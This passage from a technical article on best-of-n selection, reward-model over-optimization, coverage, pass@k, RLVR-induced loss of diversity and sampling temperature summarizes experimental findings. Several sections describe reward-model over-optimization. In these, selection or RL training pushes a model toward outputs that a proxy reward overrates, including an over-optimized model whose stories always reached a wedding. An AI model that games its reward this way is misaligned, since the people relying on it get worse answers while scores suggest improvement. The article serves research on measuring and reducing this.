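| Recommendations | Amazon 23%, Yelp 6%, Google 11% |

A negative share means that selecting from 64 responses did worse than taking one at random. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned one of the reward models for each dataset, it captured 22% to 70% of the improvement. A much smaller network, with 30 million parameters, captured 12% to 66% by using the generator's internal representations. Both selected from the same samples as before, so the extra improvement came entirely from better selection.

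The oracle result probably overestimates how much a practical selector could gain. With 64 attempts, one response may match the reference by luck, and no selector could predict that without seeing the reference. BLEU and ROUGE-L, which both measure word overlap, ranked the same response first in only 12% to 37% of batches. The trained selectors may also have learned less about individual users than "personalized" suggests. On the recommendation datasets, giving them another user's information changed ROUGE-L by at most 0.0008. They may mainly have learned what the reference texts have in common, which general reward models were not trained to favour.

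These results show that a tuned model's samples can differ in ways that a general reward model does not detect. They don't show how much tuning reduced variety, because the study did not test the model before tuning. On headlines, titles and tweets, the small network's gains levelled off at about 16 to 32 samples. Ma and colleagues attribute this early levelling to the length of the texts, since texts of only a few words can't differ much.

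In the opposite case, every candidate is poor and best-of-n returns the least bad one, as Rho and Lee (2025) point out in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*. Bradley–Terry scores are only relative, so no score means "good enough". In an experiment on film-review sentiment, the number of selected responses that failed a minimum standard more than doubled as the number of samples rose from 1 to 32. Adding samples can't make the best candidate worse, so the likely cause is that more poor candidates gave the reward model more chances to overrate one.

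Rho and Lee address this by letting annotators reject every response they see. The reward model learns to give a positive score only to responses that people would prefer to no response, and the program draws small batches until one contains an acceptable candidate. If none does, it can decline to answer or pass the question to a person. This cut failures by 70% compared with ordinary best-of-n. Such a threshold could also help with a repetitive model, since it would reject all 16 copies of a bad answer, while ordinary best-of-n would return one.

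### When more samples lower quality

An imperfect reward model can lead selection to worse answers as the number of samples grows. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022 with their gold reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and stood in for human judges. They sampled from a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model and selected with reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The gold score first rose and then fell, following the formula

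gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly further selection erodes the improvement. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and reaches α²/(4β).

For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, quality peaks at 4 nats with a gain of 1 point. By the standard KL formula, that takes about 147 samples. If β doubles to 0.5, the peak moves to 1 nat, or about six samples, and the gain halves. Gao and colleagues chose the formula with α and β using results for up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed its prediction at 60,000. They used the standard KL formula throughout, so their KL values would be too high if samples repeated.

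Larger reward models and more training data generally gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models were barely better than chance. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula d × (α − β × log d). When the two methods were compared at the same reward-model score, reinforcement learning eventually peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n. This complicates WebGPT's suggestion that reinforcement learning over-optimizes more easily, though the two experiments used different tasks and data.

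Aouad and colleagues studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. With limited data, their Gaussian bound of σ√(2K) on the gain becomes

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a response in the data is relevant to a new prompt. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 responses. The highest gold score grew roughly with √log M, though log M fitted almost as well in several settings.

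Under this bound, more data compensates poorly for lost spread. If data is the limiting factor, making up for a halved spread requires quadrupling the logarithm of 2pM, so a 2pM of 1,000 would have to rise to about a trillion. This follows from the Gaussian model, and the experiments did not test it.

Over-optimization also occurs with newer, tuned models. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled answers from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and selected among them with OASST, an open reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. Llama still produced correct answers, but the reward model increasingly scored incorrect ones higher.

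### Coverage

How often a model produces good answers matters more than how varied its answers are overall. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, express this as coverage. For each answer an ideal policy would give, they divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the sampling policy, then average these ratios over the ideal policy's answers. A low number means good coverage. If the ideal policy always gives the same answer, the number is the inverse of that answer's probability under the sampling policy.

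The toy policy shows how coverage differs from variety. If its common answer is the ideal one, the coverage number is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, even though the model gives that same answer 90% of the time. If one of the rare answers is ideal, the number is 1,000. A model that gives all 101 answers equally often has a coverage number of 101 whichever answer is ideal. Tuning can therefore both reduce variety and improve coverage if it concentrates probability on good answers.

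Huang and colleagues prove that when coverage, C, is at least 16, no selection method can guarantee an average quality within ¼ × √(C × ε²) of the ideal policy's, where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the sampling policy's own outputs. With a typical error, ε, of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, this worst-case limit is 0.05 if the ideal answer has a probability of 1%, and 0.16 if it has a probability of 0.1%.

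A rare answer adds little to a reward model's average error, even when its score is far off. If the root-mean-square error is ε and all of it falls on one answer with probability p, the error on that answer is ε/√p. When ε is 0.02, this is 0.2 for an answer with a probability of 1% and 0.63 for one with a probability of 0.1%. A reward model can therefore look accurate on ordinary outputs and still give very wrong scores to the rare answers that a large search finds.

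Best-of-n can achieve the best possible guarantee with a well-chosen number of samples, but only if coverage is good for every answer the ideal policy might give, not just on average. Its guarantee gets worse beyond a certain number of samples. Huang and colleagues propose a different selection rule that limits how far the returned answers can move from the model's usual distribution, so that quality does not decline as n grows. Yu and colleagues found this rule too cautious in practice, because it often failed to beat best-of-n run with the best choice of n.

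A softer version of best-of-n picks one sample at random, with probability proportional to e^(β × score). *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced over-optimization, especially with poor reward models. The analysis assumes that scores, converted to quantiles, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is false when a model gives one answer very often.

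Duplicates also weaken this rule, because every copy receives its own weight. If a batch contains 15 copies of a common answer and one rare answer that scores one point higher, the rare answer has only a 15% chance of selection when β is 1. Ordinary best-of-16 would always return it. The softer rule therefore protects more against an overrated rare answer, but it is also more likely to return a bad common one.

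### Does sameness protect against over-optimization?

When a model repeats itself, there are fewer distinct answers for the reward model to score wrongly. In the toy policy whose common answer scores highest, selection can move at most a tenth of the total probability. If true quality runs from 0 to 1, best-of-n can therefore raise or lower average quality by at most 0.1, however large n is.

The protection largely disappears if the reward model gives the common answer the lowest score. Best-of-16 then cuts that answer's probability from 90% to 18.5%, so a wrong ranking could lower quality by as much as 0.7. Repetition also makes the toy policy less likely to sample a rare answer that the reward model badly overrates, but this protection can fade as n grows. If a single overrated answer has probability 0.001, it appears in 1.6% of batches of 16, 6% of batches of 64 and 63% of batches of 1,000.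 When all 101 answers are equally likely, a given answer appears in 47% of batches of 64.

These limits follow from the arithmetic, but the experiments above did not test whether less varied models over-optimize less. Yu and colleagues showed that an instruction-tuned model can still over-optimize, but they did not measure how varied its outputs were. Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was nearly the same for both. The larger policy was therefore not better protected against over-optimization, though it may have gained less because it started with higher quality, not because its outputs were less varied.

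Yu and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses, so that a large prediction error would mark a response as unusual. On GSM8K, choosing the response with the smallest error, without using the reward score, gave a peak accuracy of 81.3% and an accuracy of 80.3% at 512 samples. Both figures were higher than when choosing by reward score. The method presumably worked well because typical answers to these problems were often right. On a prompt where most responses repeat a misconception, it would favour the misconception.

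Training can also build the reward model's errors into the common answer. If reinforcement learning has already pushed a model towards responses that the reward model overrates, selecting with the same reward model will keep choosing them. The over-optimized OpenAI model whose stories always reached a wedding party is a likely example. Best-of-64 might have found the highest-scoring wedding story, but it had little chance of finding a different kind of story. In such a case, over-optimization occurs even when n is small, because it has already happened in training.

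Selection also helps less if tuning makes responses more similar in quality without reducing the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the reward score is true quality plus independent Gaussian noise. On average, the share of a score increase that reflects better quality equals the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score. The table applies this result to best-of-16, using made-up spreads for quality and noise.

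| Case | Spread of quality | Spread of errors | Rise in score | Rise in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied samples | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| Both spreads shrink | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Only quality spread shrinks | 0.3 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 0.27 |

When both spreads shrink together, the score overstates the improvement by 0.12 points, compared with 0.39 for the varied samples. Low diversity reduces the overstatement in that case, but it also reduces the benefit of selection. When only the spread of quality shrinks, the overstatement grows to 0.76 points. Quality never falls in this model, so Gao and colleagues conclude that their falling gold scores must have another cause, such as errors that are not Gaussian or that depend on quality.

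One experiment at Google is consistent with a growing share of error. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) trained several reward models on the same summarization data and sampled five summaries per post at intervals during RLHF. The reward models agreed less and less about how to rank the summaries, particularly when the KL penalty was weak. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to the policy moving away from the responses in the reward models' training data. Increasingly similar summaries could have had the same effect, because small errors change the ranking when the real differences are small. Measuring the spread of scores at each interval would help distinguish these explanations.

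Even before RLHF, reward models that started from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses from the same 16 samples more than half the time. This disagreement is harmless if the two responses are paraphrases of equal quality, but it may also mean that one reward model scored a flawed response highest. Averaging several reward models reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. In one case, every model in the group gave a high score to a long reply that did not answer the user.

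Selection among semantic duplicates can still favor the reward model's errors, because equally good outputs can get different scores. If those scores were independent and Gaussian, best-of-16 would raise the expected score by 1.77 standard deviations without improving quality. Exact duplicates always get the same score, so any protection that duplication gives against this error is much weaker when outputs repeat only the meaning and not the text.

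## Experiments with answers that can be checked

In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can often replace the reward model by comparing a final answer with the known one or running code against tests. If the checker makes no mistakes, the success rate of best-of-n is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. Any failure then means that no sample was correct, rather than that the wrong one was selected.

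Sampling a model repeatedly often produces correct answers to problems that it gets wrong with a single sample. In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) report that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model, solved 26.5% of a set of mathematics problems with one sample and 81.3% with 256.

### Estimating pass@k

If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers don't know p, and using the observed share of correct samples in its place gives an estimate that is too low on average. Instead, they draw n samples, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and calculate

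1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k, taken from the n samples, that contain only wrong answers. Suppose one sample in ten is correct and k is 5. Half of all batches of five include the correct sample, so the estimate is 0.5, while putting 0.1 into the first formula gives 0.41. The estimator comes from OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Researchers average it over all the problems in a test.

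A model can lead on pass@1 and fall far behind on pass@100. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three problems. One model solves them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.001, and another with probabilities of 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. The first has a pass@1 of 53% and the second 13%. The second is ahead by 11 samples, and its pass@100 is 99.8%, against 70% for the first. The first model almost always fails the third problem, so extra samples mostly repeat the failure.

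When samples are independent, low diversity affects pass@k only through p, the chance that a single sample solves the problem. Two models that each solve a problem 10% of the time have the same pass@k on it, even if one repeats a single mistake and the other makes a hundred different ones. Low diversity lowers pass@k when it pushes p close to zero on some problems. A model that solves every problem half the time has a pass@10 of 99.9%, while a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest stays at 50% for any k.

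### PlanSearch

Wang and colleagues, mostly at Scale AI, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. The tuned versions generally did better with one sample. With many samples, the base versions caught up or moved ahead on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a harder set of contest problems, only DeepSeek's base version did so. The group thinks the likely reason is that base models haven't been trained to give a single strong response.

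The reversal can matter even without a perfect checker. Contest problems come with a few public tests, but a larger hidden set determines whether a program is correct. When the group discarded samples that failed the public tests, base models almost always beat the pass@1 of their tuned versions.

The group's own method, PlanSearch, is meant to make a tuned model's programs differ in their ideas. It first prompts the model for observations about the problem, usually three to six. It then prompts for new observations based on each combination of up to two of these. The model turns each resulting combination into a plan in plain language, writes a second plan after criticizing the first, and converts the plans into code. The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems solved by models that are now old.

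| Model | One sample | 200 ordinary samples | 200 PlanSearch samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0 | 53.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 41.3 | 60.6 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4 | 53.2 | 70.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3 | 55.6 | 77.0 |
| o1-mini | 69.5 | 90.8 | 91.3 |

Drawing 200 samples raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 37 points with PlanSearch, compared with 15 points with ordinary sampling. The method made almost no difference to o1-mini, a reasoning model that already solved over 90% of the problems with repeated sampling. PlanSearch uses about six times as many tokens per program. When both methods used the same number of tokens, it did better than ordinary sampling only above roughly 10,000 tokens per problem.

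A smaller experiment suggests why ideas matter more than wording. The group asked GPT-4o-mini for five solution sketches for each of 75 problems, then 25 programs based on each sketch. Programs from the same sketch tended to nearly all pass or nearly all fail. Twenty-five programs built on the same wrong idea are therefore semantic duplicates for the purpose of selection, since they usually fail together.

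To measure variety, the group took up to 40 programs per problem, had a model summarize the idea behind each, and asked GPT-4o-mini whether each pair shared an idea. The diversity score is the fraction of pairs judged to have different ideas, or one minus the collision probability for ideas. A model that splits its programs evenly among four ideas therefore scores about 0.75. Across models and search methods, a higher score was associated with a larger relative improvement from pass@1 to pass@200.

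The correlation is strong in the group's plots, but part of it may come from how they measured improvement. Dividing by pass@1 makes the gain look larger for any method with a lower pass@1, and PlanSearch often lowers pass@1 because it spreads samples over more ideas. A model with a high pass@1 also has little room to improve. At a pass@1 of 69.5%, o1-mini could improve by at most 44% in relative terms, however varied its programs were.

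### Covering more than one approach

A cleaner test changes the number of ideas in a batch while keeping the average quality of its samples the same. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics. They count two correct solutions as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or take a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry.

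GPT-5.2 wrote four plans for each problem, and the group kept the plans that a 4-billion-parameter model could follow to a correct answer. The group then removed problems with fewer than three distinct plans, which left 469 problems for evaluation. Three other models wrote many solutions from each plan. To build a batch of 16 solutions, the group picked one, two or four plans at random and took equal numbers of solutions from each. Because the plans are always picked at random, a solution is equally likely to be correct, on average, in all three kinds of batch.

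The table gives accuracy with 16 solutions, first for batches that follow one plan and then for batches that follow four plans. For best-of-16, the group used a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and ranked solutions by their lowest-scoring step.

| Model writing the solutions | Majority vote | Best-of-16 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 58.1 → 64.9 | 67.0 → 72.7 | 81.7 → 86.2 |
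| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 45.0 → 57.4 | 46.5 → 54.9 | 69.3 → 77.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2 → 71.6 | 72.6 → 78.8 | 83.9 → 89.2 |

Using four approaches instead of one raised every figure by 4 to 12 points. For pass@k, this helped about as much as doubling the number of samples. Eight GPT-4o-mini solutions covering four approaches had a pass rate of 85.3%, compared with 83.9% for 16 solutions that all followed one. As the PlanSearch sketches illustrate, the likely reason is that if a model can't carry out a particular plan, trying it 16 times is almost useless, while spreading the attempts over four plans makes it more likely that at least one is workable. With four approaches, the best-of-16 figures are still 10 to 22 points below pass@16, so the reward model often selected an incorrect solution when a correct one was available.

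Single-plan batches are an extreme case, since ordinary sampling usually mixes approaches to some extent. The plans also came from a much stronger model. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own plans, moving from one approach to four raised best-of-16 only from 74.6% to 75.8%, a difference that could be due to chance, and pass@16 from 84.6% to 86.7%. Many problems offer no choice of approach. The group's filter kept 0.7% of GSM8K's school-level problems, 33% of the MATH training set and 49% of the harder OlympiadBench. Still, because the same model wrote every batch, this experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison of two Olmo 3 models matched on accuracy, in which voting helped the more varied model more.

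Common diversity measures would have missed much of this difference. Lee and colleagues asked people to judge whether 80 pairs of correct solutions used the same approach, then compared those judgments with word-pair overlap and embedding distance. Solutions to the same problem share a lot of text whatever their approach, because they restate the conditions, define the same quantities and format the answer the same way. This shared text made up about 61% of the words in a typical solution. Light rewording was also enough to make two solutions with the same approach look further apart than two with different approaches. In a larger test with an AI judge that agreed with people on 85% of pairs, five common measures could usually distinguish a batch with one approach from a batch with two, but were much worse at distinguishing two from three, or three from four.

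### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem, a checker marks the attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes right attempts more likely. Unlike preference tuning, RLVR needs no human comparisons and has no learned reward model to exploit.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started a dispute about what this training adds. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one sample, but their base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 samples. In one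 training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. A mathematics checker usually looks only at the final answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. The base model gave at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they tested this on only two problems. They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, raised pass@k at every k tested.

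### Replies to Yue and colleagues

In reply, some researchers accept the crossover but interpret it differently. Wen and colleagues argued that pass@k should count only answers reached by valid reasoning. Liu and colleagues, who trained a model called ProRL, argued that longer training on more varied tasks does extend what a model can solve.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the decline to training on problems that the model can already solve. RLVR typically draws about eight attempts per problem. If even one is correct, the model probably solves the problem about an eighth of the time, and its pass@256 is already almost 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it concentrates probability on the usual solutions. Training a 7-billion-parameter model from the fifth pass through the training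 data to the twentieth raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

During the same training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times. It lost more problems than it gained, so a fall in the total can hide real gains. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no correct attempt among the eight, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. But 256 failures don't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem, since a model that solves it once in a thousand attempts would still fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. Yue's group acknowledges that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. In practice, it is more useful to measure which problems a model can solve within a realistic number of samples.

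*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) analyses the trade-off mathematically. Suppose one approach solves eight problems out of ten and another solves the other two. A base model that uses each approach half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@10 of 99.9%. If training raises the use of the first approach to 90%, pass@1 rises to 74% but pass@10 falls to 93%. Liu proves that when each approach is the only way to solve certain problems, a gain in pass@1 must lower success on some problem. If success falls on the hardest problems, the base model is certain to overtake the trained model at large k. If one approach is at least as good as the others on every problem, shifting to it doesn't lower success on any problem. The proof assumes a fixed list of approaches, so it doesn't show whether training can teach a new one.

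### How often the curves really cross

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, questioned whether the published curves show a crossover. Estimates of pass@50 and pass@51 reuse the same samples, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. Yang instead used one confidence band covering all values of k, and required it to show that the trained model leads at a small k and trails at a larger one. Of nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, only one met this standard, and it did so narrowly, before any correction for multiple comparisons. The nine included four that Yue's group had used.

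The other crossovers may still be real. Yang used a different set of 1,000 problems, and a test of that size often misses small losses. For ProRL at 16,000 tokens, Yang estimated only a 14% chance of confirming a crossover of the size the data suggested.

The token limit can also create or hide a crossover, because a checker marks unfinished answers wrong and base models tend to write longer answers. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, 31% of one base model's answers were cut off, compared with 12% for DeepScaleR, a model trained from it. At that limit, DeepScaleR stayed ahead throughout. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, few answers were cut off and the base model overtook DeepScaleR.

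Yang then tested four trained models at the higher limit on 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data. The table shows each model's lead over its starting model in percentage points. The last column is the difference between the two leads, or how much less the trained model gained from 128 samples than its starting model did.

| Trained model | Lead with 1 sample | Lead with 128 | Gain lost |
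|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 7.6 | −2.0 | 9.6 |
| ProRL 1.5B | 11.4 | −2.1 | 13.5 |
| AceReason 7B | 5.3 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 3.7 | −0.1 | 3.8 |

Only the two smaller models have a statistically supported crossover. ProRL's crossover counts against the argument that longer training removes the problem, though one model isn't enough to refute it. All four models gained less from repeated sampling than the models they started from. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a model that solves more problems on the first attempt has fewer left to solve.

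In a separate experiment, Yang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in several ways and drew up to 4,096 samples per problem on 3,000 new problems. Four versions trained with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, fell behind the base model at around 200 samples and were 10 to 17 problems behind at 4,096. The confidence band confirmed this crossover for one of the four. A version trained on reference solutions gained about half as much as the GRPO versions at one sample, but was still 24 problems ahead of the base model at 4,096. In 256 samples, the base model gave 18.2 different final answers per problem, compared with 8.6 for the version trained on reference solutions and about 4 for the GRPO versions.

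### Problems stuck on one wrong answer

The losses came from a small number of problems. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On the full set, DeepScaleR never solved 33 problems that its base model had solved at least once, and it solved 12 that its base model never had.

Yang showed that removing the 33 problems eliminates the crossover. At 128 samples, this result was guaranteed, because removing those problems removes every loss and leaves every gain. Chance also accounts for some of the 33, since the base model had solved about half of them only once. The models' answers are better evidence. On the problems that DeepScaleR and ProRL never solved, more than half of the answers were one repeated wrong answer, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that the trained models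 sometimes solved. Almost all the answers were complete, so the token limit was not the cause.

The mistake was hard to correct. For nine such problems from an earlier test, Yang started ProRL's answer with the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution by the base model, and ProRL still reached the right answer only 17% of the time. This is the same situation as the toy policy with the common answer ranked worst, except that the better answers have become too rare to appear in a batch of realistic size.

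*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to a similar group, problems that the base model rarely answers correctly. It points out that repeated sampling and reranking are most useful on these problems, because they add little when a model usually answers correctly.

### What carries over to preference tuning

The sizes of these losses don't carry over to selection against a reward model, because most open-ended prompts have many acceptable answers and a reward model gives partial credit where a checker gives none. Lee's group also found that RLVR can reduce the variety of approaches without lowering pass@k. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the average number of approaches among 16 correct solutions fell from 2.3 to 1.8, while pass@32 on a different set of problems rose from 60% to 64%.

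The arithmetic of repeated sampling does carry over. As in the earlier Gaussian comparison of a tuned and an untuned model, a lead at one sample doesn't show which model is better for best-of-n. Like RLVR, RLHF reinforces answers that the model itself has sampled, which favours the common ones. The parallel is weaker for DPO, which usually trains on a fixed set of pairs. The comparison of base and instruction-tuned models by Wang and colleagues is closer to ordinary chatbots, but it doesn't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of the other training stages.

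At the batch sizes developers commonly use, the trained model may still be the better choice. DeepScaleR and ProRL fell behind their base model only at 22 and 25 samples, respectively, so both were ahead at 16 even with a perfect checker.

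## Experiments with sampling temperature

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to make a tuned model's samples differ, since it needs no retraining and no new prompt. At temperature 2, a ratio of 100 to 1 between two tokens' probabilities becomes 10 to 1. The table shows the effect on three sets of three tokens. The last column gives the chance that 16 draws include anything other than the most likely token.

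| Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 | Chance of an alternative at 1, 1.5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.44, 0.32, 0.24 | 0.42, 0.32, 0.26 | over 99.9% at each |
| Peaked: 0.99, 0.009, 0.001 | 0.949, 0.041, 0.010 | 0.887, 0.085, 0.028 | 15%, 57%, 85% |
| Very peaked: 0.9999, 0.00009, 0.00001 | 0.9975, 0.0020, 0.0005 | 0.988, 0.009, 0.003 | 0.2%, 4%, 18% |

The flat distribution already gives varied batches, so a higher temperature adds little. The peaked distribution benefits most. In the very peaked distribution, the other tokens start with such low probabilities that most batches of 16 still contain only one distinct token at temperature 2.

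A token with zero probability stays at zero at any temperature, and many programs set small probabilities to zero before drawing. Top-p sampling, a common way to do this, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.95 and a temperature of 1, it keeps only the first token in each of the two peaked rows, so every draw from a given row is the same.

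### When a model is too certain

Some chatbots have even more peaked distributions than the very peaked example. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls. The log-probabilities of the two answers were 14.75 nats apart, which made A about 2.5 million times as likely as B. At temperature 2, the highest setting the API accepts, A would still be about 1,600 times as likely, and a batch of 16 would have a 1% chance of containing a B. Jang and colleagues calculate that a 70/30 split would need a temperature near 17. The instruction widened the gap, which was only 6.5 nats without it.

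They also tried different temperatures on 13 questions from US opinion surveys, with GPT-4o answering as 100 different people. They compared its answers with the real survey answers by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move for two distributions to match. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 reduced the distance only from 0.479 to 0.463. Changing top-p made even less difference.

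GPT-4o could nevertheless describe the distributions that it failed to sample from. On five made-up distributions, the average distance from the target was 0.52 when GPT-4o sampled directly and 0.03 when it wrote down the probabilities and ordinary software drew the samples. The model therefore had information about the distributions that was missing from its next-token probabilities, which are what temperature changes.

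Asking for 20 draws in one reply also worked well, but separate replies listed the draws in almost the same order, so a second list would add little. Both methods suit short answers that a model can list with their probabilities, but they don't directly supply 16 different essays for a reward model to compare.

Models differ in how often they repeat the same answer. When prompted for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of calls and Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 47 every time, while GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, came up in only 11%. The same temperature setting can therefore have very different effects on different models.

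### Unsuitable tokens

The three-token example leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, which can contain 100,000 tokens or more. Suppose one token fits the context and has a probability of 0.999, while 100,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.001 equally. Each unsuitable token remains very unlikely at higher temperatures, but there are so many that the chance of drawing one of them rises from 0.1% at temperature 1 to 6.6% at 1.3, 32% at 1.5 and 91% at 2.

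Real probabilities fall off less evenly than this, so the damage usually builds up more slowly. But a long answer has many chances to include an unsuitable token. If each token has a 0.5% chance of being unsuitable, 63% of 200-token answers will contain at least one.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, analyse this trade-off using precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's outputs that are plausible under a reference distribution, such as human writing. Recall is the share of the reference distribution that the model's outputs cover, so unlike entropy, it does not increase when a model produces more varied nonsense. They prove an upper bound on both measures that falls as the temperature rises, because the model moves towards choosing tokens at random and almost no random string is sensible text. In a simplified model of language,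 they show that recall typically rises and then falls as the temperature increases.

Few continuations are sensible. For programming-contest problems, Verine and colleagues estimate that about 0.03% of the vocabulary accounts for 90% of the probability, even at the point in a typical solution where the model is least certain.

Their experiments mostly followed the theory. A small model trained on multiplication gained recall as the temperature rose, then lost all of it. Recall rose little or not at all before falling in Llama 3.1 models writing contest programs and in smaller models writing stories. For the contest programs, they defined recall as pass@100 minus pass@1, which is the gain from drawing 100 samples and selecting with a perfect checker. Raising the temperature therefore added little to that gain, even without reward model errors.

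### A new starting point for KL divergence

Changing the temperature changes the sampling policy, so the KL divergence of selection is then measured from the model at the new temperature. The standard KL formula therefore leaves out the divergence caused by the temperature change itself.

Suppose each of the toy policy's 101 answers is a single token. Sampling at temperature 2 lowers the common answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.23 and raises each rare answer's from 0.001 to 0.0077. This change alone gives a KL divergence of 1.26 nats from the original policy. If the common answer scores worst, best-of-16 lowers its probability further, and the distribution of selected answers is 3.87 nats from the original. If the common answer scores best, selection raises its probability again, and the divergence is only 0.09 nats. A plot that uses the standard formula would place both cases at 1.84 nats.

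### Llama 2's reward curves

Meta published an early set of temperature curves in 2023 for Llama 2-Chat, its open chat model. Meta was using rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on its highest-scoring responses. It plotted the maximum and median reward among 1 to 100 samples, averaged over its training prompts. The maximum kept rising with more samples while the median stayed flat. Meta interpreted the gap between them as the potential gain from training on the best response. The gap is also a rough measure of the gain from best-of-n, since the median is close to the expected score of a single sample unless the scores are strongly skewed.

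Meta then plotted the maximum reward at several temperatures for a version with only supervised tuning and one trained with RLHF. The best temperature changed during training. For the RLHF version, it was between 1.2 and 1.3 with 10 to 100 samples, above the 0.7 to 1.0 that Lambert gives as common practice. Meta concluded that developers need to readjust the temperature as training proceeds.

Under the Gaussian formula for best-of-n, the best temperature can also depend on the number of samples. Suppose a higher temperature lowers the average score by 0.3 but raises the standard deviation by 0.15. The larger standard deviation adds 0.15 × c_n to the expected best score, where c_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. This gain exceeds the 0.3 loss once c_n is above 2, which happens between 25 and 30 samples, so the lower temperature is better with fewer samples.

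Meta's curves show reward-model scores, not human judgements of the selected responses. Some of the gain at high temperatures could therefore come from unusual text that the reward model scored too highly. Meta had reduced this risk by varying the temperature when it collected responses for annotators to compare, so the reward model's training data included some high-temperature text.

More varied responses may also be easier to rank. On Meta's helpfulness data, the reward model's ranking matched the annotators' on 81% of pairs in which one response was significantly better, but on only 55% of pairs in which the difference was negligible. In a batch of near-identical responses, most pairs differ negligibly.

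### A similar shift after self-training

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, found that a high temperature worked best after a different kind of training. They drew 32 solutions per training question from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and took the most common final answer. They fine-tuned PaLM on every solution that reached this answer, without checking whether the answer was correct.

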